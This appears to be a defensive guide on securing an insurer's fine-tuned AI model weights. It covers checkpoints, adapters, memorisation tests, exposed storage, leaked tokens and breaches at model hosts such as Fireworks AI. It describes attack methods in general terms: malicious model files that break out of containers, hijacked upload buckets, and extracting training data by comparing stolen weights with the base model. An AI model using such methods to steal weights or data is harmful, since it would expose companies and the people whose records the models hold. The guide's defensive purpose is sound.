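Running stolen weights costs a thief little. RAND estimated that a frontier model's computing cost was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and thought an attacker without the architecture might work it out from the weights. B is even easier to run, since its architecture is public and a single good graphics card can run a model of its size.

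RAND calls weights valuable mainly because they combine the results of huge spending on computing, data and research. Most of the spending behind B went into its public base model, so how much each of the insurer's files is worth depends on how much of the fine-tuning it contains.

**Late checkpoints.** The insurer released checkpoint 17, but a thief who took only rejected checkpoints could still have a very good copy. Checkpoints 16 and 18 went through almost the same training, so they probably summarise claims almost as well. Suppliers also treat intermediate checkpoints as working models. OpenAI lets customers query them like the final version, and Google lets customers choose any Gemini checkpoint as the default.

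**Early checkpoints.** An early checkpoint's value to a thief depends on where training began. The insurer trained C, the fraud classifier, from scratch, so a checkpoint from the first few minutes may do little better than guessing. B started from a model that could already summarise documents, so its first checkpoint can too. But that checkpoint may have learned little from the insurer's claims, so a thief would gain little over the free base model.

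The insurer can measure how useful each checkpoint would be to a competitor. It tested the checkpoints before choosing one to release, so it may still have the scores, and it can rerun the test if not. A checkpoint that scored almost as well as the release needs the same protection. One that scored poorly is less useful to a competitor but may still be unsafe to leave exposed, because even a poor summariser may have memorised a customer's details.

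**Checkpoints from before safety training.** Suppose the insurer trained B in two stages, first on claims and then on examples that taught it not to reveal medical details to staff who don't need them. A checkpoint saved between the stages would have been trained on the claims but not on the restriction, which could make it worth more than the release to someone who wants those details. The team should record the purpose of each stage in the inventory, because it can't be worked out from a step number alone.

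**Adapters.** An adapter's value depends on whether the thief can get its base model. B's base model is public, so if the team had trained an adapter, the 34 MB file would have been worth as much to a thief as the 16 GB one. A team that has merged an adapter into its base model should list both the merged model and the adapter.

**Optimiser state** makes up most of a full checkpoint but adds little to the value of the theft. It saves time for a thief who wants to train the model further, but he can also do that from the weights alone with a fresh optimiser. Deleting it therefore cuts storage costs more than it reduces the risk.

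### Getting training data out of stolen weights

B was trained on real claims, so the insurer also needs to know whether a thief could recover those claims from the model. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a stolen model may disclose its training data. The warning appears in its discussion of federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

In federated learning, each participant trains the shared model on its own data and sends the updated weights to a central server. The Exchange explains that a dishonest server can manipulate the weights it sends out, then compare them with the weights that come back to isolate the participant's data. Someone who stole B could make a similar comparison, because the base model is public and subtracting its weights from B's leaves exactly what the fine-tuning changed. But the thief couldn't have manipulated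 the weights beforehand, and the difference would combine thousands of updates from all the claims. The Exchange's example is therefore weak evidence that anyone could reconstruct the claims used to fine-tune B in this way.

Adapters contain the same kind of difference in a compact form. Palo Alto Networks says that stolen adapters could expose sensitive information from fine-tuning. Its researchers showed that they could copy the adapters, but this doesn't establish that customers' data can be extracted from them.

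A simpler attack is to prompt the stolen model until it repeats memorised text. A thief with the files has unlimited attempts and can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. He can also run the same text through the public base model. If B gives a sentence about a particular claimant a much higher probability than the base model does, that sentence, or one very like it, may have been in the training data.

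How much B has memorised depends on its own data and training, and the insurer can test this before any theft:

1. Choose 500 claims from the training data and 500 similar claims that B has never seen.
2. Give B the first half of each claim and ask it to continue.
3. Count how many second halves it reproduces almost word for word, and compare the two groups.

The second group matters because claims contain a lot of standard wording that any model could guess. If B completes 40 of the 500 training claims and 2 of the others, it has probably memorised about 38, and someone should check whether these contain names or medical details. A result of zero would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a thief might find better prompts.

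The insurer should run the test on checkpoint 20 as well as on the release. If the team rejected the last three checkpoints because they had started to memorise the examples, those three may be the worst to lose. Checkpoint 17 is the better choice for a thief who wants a good summariser, but one who wants claimants' details might do better with checkpoint 20.

### Copies that other people hold

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights involved copies that the developer had given to other people. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and by early March 2023 the files were circulating online. In January 2024, a model called "Miqu" appeared online. The French company Mistral said it was one of its own and had come from an early-access customer.

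RAND is probably referring to these two leaks when it says that one of the most capable models of its time has irreversibly leaked in at least one known case, "and arguably two". It relies on press reports for both. According to the headline of the Mistral report, the company's chief executive confirmed the leak.

In both cases, the model itself leaked, not just access keys or customer data. As far as these accounts show, nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral. Better security on the companies' own storage wouldn't have stopped someone who already had a copy from passing it on. Neither company could undo the leak by deleting its own files or cancelling a login.

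B has far fewer recipients than LLaMA had, and hardly anyone outside the insurer would want it as a general-purpose model. But the insurer may have sent it to a consultant for testing or to a partner who processes some of its claims. Most people who test a model only need its answers. RAND similarly says that most uses of a model at AI companies don't require free access to the full weights. The insurer could give the consultant a login to B instead of the files, and cancel the login when the work is done. It can ask recipients to delete copies it has already sent and record their replies, but it can't check every laptop at another company.

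### The insurer's inventory

The insurer can now make a first inventory. It leaves out Component A because the insurer has never changed that model's weights, and B's base model because it is already public.

| File | Place | Owner | Readers | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: twenty full checkpoints, 2.24 TB | Training bucket | Claims analytics team | Unknown; the access rules name a group | 30 November 2026, except number 17 |
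| B: release weights, 16 GB | Model registry | Claims analytics team | Four engineers and the release software | Six months after B's successor goes live |
| B: 4-bit copy, 4 GB | An engineer's laptop | That engineer | That engineer | 16 October 2026 |
| B: adapter from an early trial, 34 MB | Experiment tracker | None; the engineer has left | Unknown | 31 October 2026, once someone has access |
| B: upload copy, 16 GB | Staging bucket | Platform team | Platform team and the host | Immediately |
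| B: production copy | The host | Contract manager | The host has to say | End of contract, with written confirmation |
| B: test copy | A consultant | Contract manager | The consultant's staff | Requested; no reply yet |
| B: backup of the training bucket | Backup account | IT operations | Two administrators | 90 days after the originals |
| C: current version and six older ones | The insurer's servers | Fraud team | Fraud team and IT operations | Older versions by 31 December 2026 |
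| D: tuned model and any checkpoints | The supplier | Contract manager | The supplier has to say | End of contract, with written confirmation |
| Cancelled pilot: checkpoints trained on staff emails | An old project's bucket | IT security, for now | Unknown | As soon as the legal team agrees |

Every row should name an owner at the insurer, even if the file is elsewhere, because someone has to chase the host or the consultant. The readers column should include programs as well as people. It should also include anyone who can change the access rules, since they could give themselves access. If the rules name a group, the owner has to look up who is in it. A group called "data-science" may have had five members when the team set up the bucket and sixty now.

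If the insurer deletes nineteen of B's checkpoints on 30 November, the backup will still contain them until the end of February. The team has to confirm that checkpoint 17 opens and runs before it deletes the rest. Otherwise, it could lose its only way of moving B to another host.

The three rows with unknown readers are the most urgent, starting with the pilot. Nobody needs the pilot's checkpoints any more, they may contain staff emails, and until last week they had no owner to notice if a stranger downloaded them.

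## Finding and closing exposed storage

The insurer doesn't yet know who can read the cancelled pilot's checkpoints, B's training bucket or the adapter in the experiment tracker. The people who set them up can't say for certain, because one forgotten setting can give access to people they never meant to include. Someone has to check the settings and then test access from outside.

### How a storage service decides who can read a file

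A request for a file in cloud storage can succeed in four ways. The person or program making the request may have an account with a suitable permission, such as "can read every bucket in this project". The bucket's own rules may allow access to a particular account, a group or everyone. The request may use a signed link, a web address that contains the permission and works for anyone who has the address. Or it may include a key, a long secret string that programs use instead of a login.

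Any one of these is normally enough to grant access, unless another rule explicitly forbids it. Even if the rules on B's training bucket name only the claims analytics team, other people may still be able to read the checkpoints. An administrators' group may have permission to read every bucket in the account, or an engineer may have emailed the consultant a signed link in the spring.

Buckets on Amazon's S3 storage service are private by default, so when one is public, somebody has usually changed its settings. They might do this when a contractor needs a 16 GB file that day, because the file is too large to email and making the bucket public takes a few clicks.

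| Failure | Check that reveals it | Setting that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can list or read the bucket | Try both from a computer with no login, then from an unrelated personal account | The cloud's block on public access, switched on for the whole account |
| A signed link covers too much or lasts too long | Search code, documents and chats for links; look in the access logs for requests that used one | Replace the key that signed it; issue links to one file, read-only, for an hour |
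| Someone left a key in code | Scan the code's full history, including employees' own public projects, and test whether each key still works | Revoke the key; give its replacement access to less; scan new code before it goes online |
| A server answers without a login | Scan the organisation's internet addresses from outside and open whatever answers | A login, and a firewall that admits only the company network |
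| Software uploads to a bucket whose name outsiders can predict | Check the software's version and who owns each bucket it uses | Updated software, and a bucket that the team has created and named in the upload settings |

Listing a bucket and reading its files are separate permissions, so the outside test has to cover both. *Stratosphere* (2023), a study of vulnerable cloud storage, found a defence contractor's bucket that let anyone see hundreds of document names but not open the documents. The names alone revealed a good deal about the contractor's work. A thief could use a list of B's checkpoints to decide which files to go after.

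Testing with an unrelated Google account catches buckets that are open to "allAuthenticatedUsers", a group in Google's storage. The group includes anyone logged in to any Google account, but an engineer could easily take the name to mean the company's own staff. A test without a login would be denied access to such a bucket, and the team would wrongly conclude that the bucket was closed.

Blocking public access doesn't disable signed links or leaked keys, so the other checks are still necessary after it.

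### How many buckets are open

Nobody knows how many buckets are open by mistake. The best counts come from services that search for open buckets and index what they find. *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025) used one called GrayhatWarfare, which listed 453,296 open buckets at four cloud providers in January 2024, about 70 per cent of them at Amazon. Six months earlier it had listed almost 650,000, so the count depends a lot on when someone looks and on which buckets owners have asked the service to remove.

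Many of these buckets are probably public on purpose. Pictures are the most common file type in them, as expected for storage behind websites. The study searched for leaked keys and skipped any file over 100 MB, so it doesn't show how many of the buckets contain models.

The index is a risk to anyone with an open bucket because it records file names and sizes and lets users search by file type. Model files are therefore about as easy to find as spreadsheets. The insurer can search for its own name and its projects' names to look for exposed files, but an empty result only means that this service hasn't found any.

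The AI service 302.ai, which resells access to other firms' models such as ChatGPT and Claude, is an example of what an AI company's open bucket can contain. In October 2026, Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* described the company's publicly accessible storage bucket on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 TB. Most of that was images, video and audio. The bucket also held documents that users had uploaded and more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates.

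Cybernews doesn't report any model weights among the files, which makes sense because a reseller sends its customers' prompts to other companies' models and doesn't need to hold those models itself. The leak was serious for the people in the chats, but it wasn't model theft. It is easy to miscount as model theft because the bucket was large and the company has "AI" in its name.

The researchers found the bucket on 2 August, told 302.ai on 11 August, and saw that the bucket was closed on 8 September. It was therefore open for at least 37 days, including four weeks after the warning. The researchers have no evidence that anyone malicious downloaded the files, but only 302.ai could check the bucket's access records, and only if it had kept them.

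### How soon strangers find one

A stranger must know a bucket's name to get into it. There is no public list of all S3 bucket names, as APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) explains, so strangers guess. Their programs try combinations of company names and words such as "production" and "backup".

For *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023) put 112 public decoy buckets on S3 in February 2022, filled them with tempting fake files, such as a client list and a private key, and recorded every visit for six months. Someone listed the contents of the first bucket within 40 minutes. The first download came after 27 days, and the average time to a bucket's first download was 78 days.

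A bucket's name strongly affected how many visitors it drew. Buckets named after companies drew visits from an average of 195 internet addresses each, compared with about one for buckets with unguessable names that the researchers had told nobody about. Nobody downloaded anything from this second group. Of the words the team added to an organisation's name, "production" attracted the most visitors.

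In a second trial, in October 2022, the researchers named 120 buckets after 60 large American companies. Buckets named after financial companies had about 16 visiting addresses each in a month, compared with 28 for technology companies. Each bucket also contained a document with a username and password for a decoy server. Eight visitors read the document and tried the credentials, making more than 3,000 login attempts between them.

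Nine days into the second trial, Amazon warned the researchers that two of the 120 buckets were exposing sensitive information. That is a low share, although the researchers had encrypted the fake financial data partly to avoid setting off alarms. An insurer shouldn't count on its cloud company to warn it.

Orca Security, which sells cloud security products, found similar speeds in 2023. According to TechTarget, the company ran decoys in nine kinds of cloud environment for six months. Cyware's news brief *Uncovering attacker tactics through cloud honeypots* (2023) reports that strangers found the decoy S3 buckets in under an hour and keys left on GitHub in under five minutes.

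An open bucket called "claims-model-production", with the insurer's name in front, could therefore have visitors on its first day. One with a random name might go unnoticed for months, but the name offers little protection, since anyone who sees it in a script or a shared link can open the bucket. It is less clear whether visitors would take a model, because the decoy files in the first trial were small and none of the decoys in either trial was a set of weights. A scanning program that grabs every small file might well skip a 16 GB model but take a 34 MB adapter, which is no bigger than a batch of photos.

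### Links that open too much

In June 2023, researchers at the security company Wiz found a signed link in a public GitHub project run by Microsoft's AI research division. The project offered free image-recognition models, and the link was for downloading them. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link opened the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private files.

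The private files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) said that no customer data was exposed. Neither company mentions any private model weights. The models in the storage account were already free to download, so the AI team's leak was one of data and keys.

Azure calls these links shared access signatures. Whoever creates one chooses which files it covers, what people can do with them and when it expires. The link in the Microsoft project covered the whole account, gave full control and lasted until 2051. With full control, a stranger could also have replaced the free models with altered ones. The models were in a file format that can run code when opened, so anyone who downloaded an altered model could have ended up running an attacker's program.

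An earlier version of the link went online in July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, someone extended it by thirty years, presumably because downloads had stopped working and this was the quickest way to restore them.

Anyone checking the storage settings would have seen a private account. Azure doesn't keep a list of links of this type, because the user's own browser creates the signature without notifying the service. The only way to revoke a link is to replace the account key that signed it, which also disables every other link signed with that key. Scanning for these links is of little use unless someone competent reviews the results. Microsoft's scan of its public code had found this link, but the company wrongly recorded the finding as a false positive.

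Microsoft recommends links that give access to as little as possible and last an hour or less, which is long enough for the host to download B's release weights. Microsoft also recommends tying each link to a stored access policy, a rule kept on the server that the owner can withdraw without replacing the account key. Wiz suggests a separate storage account for anything outsiders need to download. The insurer's staging bucket could work this way, holding a single file for an afternoon, so that a careless link would expose only the model the host was about to receive anyway.

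### Keys left in code

In the cases researchers have published, outsiders have come much closer to private weights through leaked keys than through open buckets. Engineers who keep models on Hugging Face's sharing site use access tokens, which are keys that let a program read or change whatever their owner can. Publishing a script that contains a token exposes the token.

In November 2023, Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of these tokens. He then used Hugging Face's identity-checking function to test whether each one still worked. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to accounts at 723 organisations and to over ten thousand private models.

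Lanyado rightly puts "steal" in quotation marks when he describes this, because his account gives no sign that a thief took any of the exposed weights. He demonstrated one download, of a private Microsoft model, and told the owners about their tokens. Many of them, including Microsoft and Google, revoked the tokens the same day.

The Microsoft download used an old type of token that Hugging Face had announced it was retiring. The official software blocked logins with these tokens, but the server still accepted them, so a small change to the software was enough to read private models. Hugging Face fixed this after it was reported. A team that revokes a key should therefore check that the server rejects it.

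Two years later, Wiz's *Exposure Report* (November 2025) still found working keys or other secrets from 65 per cent of the companies it examined. It covered Forbes magazine's list of fifty leading private AI firms, except for a few with no presence on GitHub. One token gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company that Wiz doesn't name. The token was in a fork (a copy of a code project) that could still be retrieved after it was deleted. Wiz doesn't say that anyone downloaded the models.

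The insurer shouldn't apply the 65 per cent to itself, because young AI companies write and publish far more code than an insurer does. It should copy Wiz's search method, though, which covered old versions of code, deleted forks, automatic logs and employees' personal projects. One company with a leak had no public code projects and only 14 members on GitHub. If the insurer scans only its official projects, it will miss any notebook that an engineer wrote while practising on B at home and published in a personal project.

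The engineer who put B's early adapter in the experiment tracker has left the insurer, and his old token may still work. The insurer can revoke it at no cost, and the tracker's administrator can then give the adapter's new owner access.

### Servers without a login

Notebook programs and experiment trackers often run as small web servers. If an engineer starts one on a rented machine without a password, anyone who finds the machine's address can open it and download the models it holds. Storage settings don't prevent this, because the server reads the files on the visitor's behalf.

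Strangers can find servers faster than they can find storage buckets. IPv4, the internet's older and still common addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a program to try them all, whereas there are far too many possible bucket names to try. In 2021, Palo Alto Networks set up 320 decoy machines around the world, including 80 databases. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Cloud Honeypots Planted by Researchers Compromised in Minutes* (2021), a single attacker broke into 96 per cent of the databases within 30 seconds. Those were not model servers, but scanning programs try addresses regardless of what they host.

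The team should scan its addresses regularly, since an engineer may run a notebook server for only a few days. A firewall that blocks outside connections unless someone has approved them is a better defence, because it also covers servers that nobody reports.

### Bucket names that an outsider can claim first

A team that secures all its own buckets can still upload its model to a bucket an outsider controls. Bucket names on Google's cloud are unique across all customers, so once an outsider registers a name, nobody else can use it. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, June 2026) describes how an outsider could exploit this on Google's Vertex AI platform. Hadad works at Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, and this flaw is separate from the ones in the company's *ModeLeak* study.

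The problem was in the software that customers use to upload a model. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket for the upload, the software built a name from the project's ID and the region, such as "my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1". It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, and created one if not. It didn't check who owned an existing bucket.

An outsider who knew the project's ID, which is often public, could create the default bucket in advance and give every Google account permission to use it. The customer's software would find the bucket and upload the model there without warning. The attack worked only if the customer accepted the default and the project didn't already have a default bucket in that region.

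Hadad concentrates on how the outsider could then swap the model for a malicious one before Google's service collected it. The service took about two and a half seconds to collect the model, and in the test an automatic program made the swap in under a second and a half. A thief who only wanted the model wouldn't have had to hurry, because the customer had already uploaded it to the thief's bucket.

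The malicious model also let the researchers obtain a credential from Google's servers, which they could use to read the files of other deployed models, including one complete model with its trained weights. They did this in their own test environment, and Unit 42 said it saw no exploitation in the wild, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026).

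Google fixed the problem in two steps. The version released on 31 March 2026 added a random string to the bucket's name, and version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, also checks who owns the bucket. Teams should install that version or a later one and still name their own bucket in the "staging_bucket" setting. They shouldn't wait for a security scanner to flag the flaw. When The Hacker News (2026) covered it, the flaw had no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue that many scanners rely on.

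The name of a deleted bucket can also become available again. *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* (Schneier, 2025) discusses software projects that still fetch files from buckets their owners have abandoned. Uploads could be at risk too. If the insurer deletes its staging bucket while a release script still sends models there, whoever registers the name next may receive B's successor. The insurer should correct the script before deleting the bucket, or keep the bucket empty and locked.

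### How many of these cases involved weights

In two of the five incidents above, anyone who found a leaked token could have accessed private weights, and in one of those the researcher downloaded a model to prove it. The Vertex AI flaw could have exposed customers' weights, but the only weights known to have been read were the researchers' own. The incidents at Microsoft and 302.ai exposed data, and Microsoft's also exposed keys. None of the five involved private weights in a publicly readable bucket or a confirmed theft of weights by a criminal.

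This doesn't show that the rate is zero. All five are public because security researchers found and reported the problem, and thieves who download a checkpoint usually don't disclose it. The largest study of open buckets didn't look for models. The insurer has good reason to think that exposed storage is common, but much less evidence about how often it contains weights that someone wants.

### Why volume alarms miss small files

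An alarm for unusually large transfers out of storage may well catch a thief who takes all twenty of B's full checkpoints. Even at 1 gigabit per second, the download would take about five hours, so someone might stop it before it finishes.

The release weights are 16 GB, or 128 gigabits, so they take 128 seconds to download over the same connection. The 34 MB adapter takes about a quarter of a second, and both downloads finish before anyone reads the alert.

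A theft may not trigger an alert. If the alert threshold is 500 GB a day, a thief could download the release weights 31 times in a day without reaching it. A 10 GB threshold would catch a single copy, but it would also trigger an alert whenever an engineer loaded the model. An engineer comparing all twenty checkpoints reads 320 GB in an afternoon, and people stop looking at alerts after a week of these false alarms.

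An alarm works better if it depends on who reads the file. Only a few people and programs should open B's weights, and the inventory lists them. The insurer can set an alert for a read by anyone else, or from outside the company's network, whatever the size of the file. It could also leave a decoy in the bucket, such as a small file called "adapter_final" that no program uses, and treat every read of it as suspicious. A small file will still have been copied by the time the alert arrives, but the insurer finds out the same day and has the reader's IP address on record.

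### What to do after finding an exposure

Suppose the insurer tests the cancelled pilot's bucket and finds that a laptop can download a checkpoint without logging in. The settings history shows that an engineer made the bucket public in August 2025, fourteen months ago. IT security, which owns the bucket for now, should take the following steps.

1. Close access. Save a copy of the current rules first, since they are evidence of who could get in. Then block public access and repeat the outside test. Don't delete the bucket, because that could destroy records the investigation needs. If a signed link caused the exposure, replace the key behind it, and warn colleagues that their own links will stop working.

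2. Preserve the logs. Copy them to an account that the bucket's users can't change, before the retention period runs out. On Azure, Wiz says, the default records are summaries that go back 93 days, and the owner has to switch on detailed logging for each storage account. If logging was off, switch it on now to see whether anyone comes back.

3. Replace the keys. Training scripts and settings files often sit next to the checkpoints, and they may contain logins for other systems. Replace every key in the exposed files, then confirm that the old ones fail. El Yadmani and colleagues found 215 working keys in open buckets and reported 160 of them to the owners, who fixed 95. Some owners closed the bucket but left the key working, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

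4. Establish whether anyone read the files. List every read since the exposure began and remove those by the organisation's own people and programs. For the rest, compare the amount sent with the size of the file, adding up partial downloads. The log will probably show an address and no name. Almost every visitor in the decoy experiment by Izhikevich and colleagues was anonymous, and many came through services that hide a user's location.

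5. Decide whom to tell. The legal team should hear on the first day. Under European and British data protection law, an organisation has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The pilot's model learned from staff emails, so the lawyers need to know whether it can repeat them, and someone should run the memorisation test on it immediately. If an outsider reported the exposure, thank them and ask what they downloaded.

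Outsiders who find exposed storage need a working way to report it. Almost half of the warnings Wiz sent after its 2025 scan didn't arrive or got no answer. If the insurer had published a monitored address for security reports on its website, the pilot's exposure might have ended a year earlier.

The list of people to tell is different for other components. If B's checkpoint were exposed, the list would include policyholders whose claims the model might reproduce. If C's were exposed, the fraud team should be among the first to know, because it may want to check recent claims for signs that someone has been testing claims on a copy of the model.

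### When there are no logs

The insurer may find that nobody switched on logging for the pilot's bucket. If so, it can't establish whether strangers downloaded checkpoints, how many did, which checkpoints they took, or when. Switching logging on now won't show what was downloaded over the last fourteen months.

Old bills may help a little in working out when weights could have been stolen, because cloud companies usually charge for data that leaves their network. Suppose each of the pilot's weight files is 16 GB. If the bills show that less than 3 GB left the bucket in every month except March, nobody can have downloaded a whole weight file over the internet within any of the other months. If 19 GB left in March, someone may have stolen a file then, or an engineer may have fetched it for a last look, and the bill doesn't show which. It may also leave out transfers to another customer's machine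 in the same cloud region, which are often free, and no monthly total can rule out the theft of a small adapter.

If there are no logs, the insurer should write "possibly copied" in the register and give the dates. "No evidence of access" would be true but misleading if nobody was collecting the evidence. The same caution applies to Microsoft's storage link, which was public for almost three years. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft says whether anyone else used it.

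If someone did copy the weights, the insurer can't get them back. A stolen key stops working once its owner revokes it, because the server checks the key at each use, but a copied weight file works without any such check. The thief can run it offline indefinitely and make unlimited copies. A court might order him to delete the file, but the insurer would first have to identify him and then take his word that he had deleted it.

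If the file was C's, the insurer could make the stolen copy less useful by having the fraud team retrain the classifier on newer claims and different warning signs. A false claim that passes the stolen version may then fail the new one. This helps only partly, because the old copy would still be a guide to how the team thinks. If the file was B's or the pilot's, retraining would not remove the personal details that the stolen copy has memorised.

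## Checking what the external host holds and who can reach it

The insurer's inventory doesn't yet show who can read B's production copy or D's tuned model, because only the host and the supplier know. The insurer can't test their systems from outside as it tested its own buckets, so it has to ask them. It will ask better questions if it knows what hosts keep and how intruders have gained access to that material before.

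### What a host stores for a customer

When the insurer uploads B, the host saves the 16 GB of weights in its own cloud storage. To answer queries, it typically copies them to the disk of each machine that runs the model and loads them into that machine's GPU memory. If B needs four machines on a busy day, the host has five saved copies, not counting backups. It may also make a compressed version that runs faster and keep the original.

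A host that also fine-tunes the model, as D's supplier does, receives the training examples and may keep several checkpoints. Hosts may also log prompts and answers, and B's logs would contain claims.

The host also holds keys. Some give access to the customer's account at the host. Others, supplied by the customer, let the host fetch training examples or weights from the customer's own bucket. Customers often store the second kind in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. A thief who finds one of these keys at the host can use it to get into the customer's storage.

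### How hosts keep customers apart

Graphics processors are expensive, so hosts often share them among customers. The host's software checks which account owns a file before opening it, and a further barrier separates programs running on the same machine.

The barrier between customers on a shared machine is often a container, which packages a program so that it can access only its own files. But containers on the same machine share one operating system. If that system has a flaw, or somebody set up a container carelessly, a program can escape and reach files in other containers. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an intruder also has to break through the software that divides up the physical machine. A dedicated machine runs only one customer's programs, but its storage and administration systems may still serve other customers.

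A hostile customer can easily get a program onto a shared machine, because some model file formats can contain code that runs when the host loads the model. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how Wiz did this at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. The researchers uploaded malicious models, broke out of their containers and moved through each service until they could read other customers' files. One of them, Hillai Ben-Sasson, said they had accessed "millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models, datasets and code.

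Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, concluded that containers aren't a secure enough barrier between customers. Wiz sells cloud security, so it gains when customers worry, but it got into all three hosts, which strongly supports his view. The hosts have since fixed the flaws Wiz reported, so the results don't show how secure the hosts are today.

In a 2024 test on Google's Vertex AI, Palo Alto Networks researchers copied a tuned model's adapter. Dark Reading's *Google AI Platform Bugs Leak Proprietary Enterprise LLMs* describes two flaws. One let a custom training job gain access to all the data services in a project. The other let a malicious model, once deployed, copy the other tuned models in the project. Because the researchers worked in their own project, they showed that one bad model could expose a company's other models, but did not show that one customer could reach another customer's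 models.

Google fixed both flaws. In 2026, Hadad again used a malicious model on Vertex AI to read the files of other deployed models, also in a test environment, so a customer shouldn't assume that the 2024 fixes prevent all such attacks. If the insurer wants to try a model from an unfamiliar source, it should do so in a separate project from B.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is a Californian company that runs and fine-tunes open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, so B's host could well be a similar company. In October 2026, intruders got into its systems twice. As far as Fireworks has said, they didn't need to break out of a container either time.

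On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder used them to read environment variables from customers' model evaluation jobs, including access keys that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks hasn't said how the intruder got the credentials.

Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic (the queries sent to a model and the answers it returns).

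A month later, on 9 November, Fireworks published a correction, which is quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Fireworks said it had known only about access to stored secrets when it issued the first bulletin. It had since found that the breach affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* gives the wording as "incomplete model weights and datasets".

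The November update also disclosed the other breach, which began on 23 October when criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), they used that provider the next day to reach those machines and run their own program, which led to "additional customer data impact". Fireworks said it detected and stopped this attack the same day. As of 25 October, it had found no further successful access to the platform that customers use.

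The weights were most likely exposed in the early October breach. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, links the incomplete models to that breach. The quoted correction is about what the first bulletin missed.

It is less clear whether the intruders also reached weights on the development machines. Claims Journal cites an unnamed person who said this breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. The Russian business outlet Инк lists model weights right after describing the attack of 24 October. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* (2026) also lists weights but doesn't link them to either breach.

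Fireworks hasn't said which or how many customers' weights were affected. It's also unclear from the word "impact" whether the intruder downloaded the weights or only had access to them.

The intruders probably wanted keys to AI models. Fireworks links the early October breach to a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, which means running AI models on someone else's account or selling that access. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted at least 14 developer platforms with security incidents in October and early November. In several of these incidents, the attackers were also after model keys. Wiz found no flaw common to all the incidents and too little evidence to blame a single group.

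None of the exposed-storage cases involved a confirmed theft of weights by criminals, so the Fireworks breach is stronger evidence that criminals can reach customers' weights, even if the attackers were looking for something else.

### What "incomplete" weights could mean

Fireworks' quoted statements don't define "incomplete", and the word could describe files of very different value to a thief:

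- **Some of the weight files are missing.** Software often splits a large model into several files. If B consists of four 4 GB files and a thief has three, he can't run the model as it is. But B's base model is public, so he could take the missing quarter from there. The patched model might work badly or surprisingly well, and the insurer could build one itself to find out.
- **The training wasn't finished.** The files would then be intermediate checkpoints, which may be nearly as good as the released model.
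- **The file is an adapter without its base model.** If the base model is open-weight, as it usually is at a host like Fireworks, the thief can download the rest for free.
- **The weights lack their settings files.** A thief can usually replace these from the public base model.

A breach notice would give the model's owner some comfort only if the affected files included no weights. A customer who receives a notice should ask for the names, sizes and fingerprints of the affected files and compare them with its own inventory. A 34 MB file would point to an adapter, and a 16 GB file to a complete set of B's weights.

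### How a key given to the host exposed Cursor

Cursor, a coding-tool company owned by SpaceX, used Fireworks to train and run models. It had issued the host a key to a read-only bucket they used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) describes what happened after an attacker obtained that key through Fireworks.

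1. The attacker copied the contents of the bucket. It held records of users' sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025, and some of these records contained working credentials.

2. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's online business tools. The attacker took archived code that wasn't in production, some customer support data, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

3. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

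The tampered copy tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to users' computers. Cursor said in its first disclosure that a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the session records came from fewer than 0.05 per cent of users, and the exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers. A few forgotten credentials let the attacker get much further into the company. Cursor says its production systems and customers' code repositories weren't affected, and it hasn't reported losing any weights.

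The bucket could easily have held weights, though. Suppose the insurer had given B's host a read-only key to the whole training bucket so that an engineer didn't have to copy checkpoint 17 to a staging bucket. A thief who took that key from the host could download all twenty checkpoints from the insurer's storage, including nineteen that the host had never received. Making the key read-only wouldn't prevent this, because downloading the files only requires read access.

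A key that opens only the staging bucket would expose far less, but the insurer should still revoke it once the upload finishes. Otherwise the key may stay in the host's systems for years and give access to anything the team later puts in that bucket.

### What Uber and Notion lost

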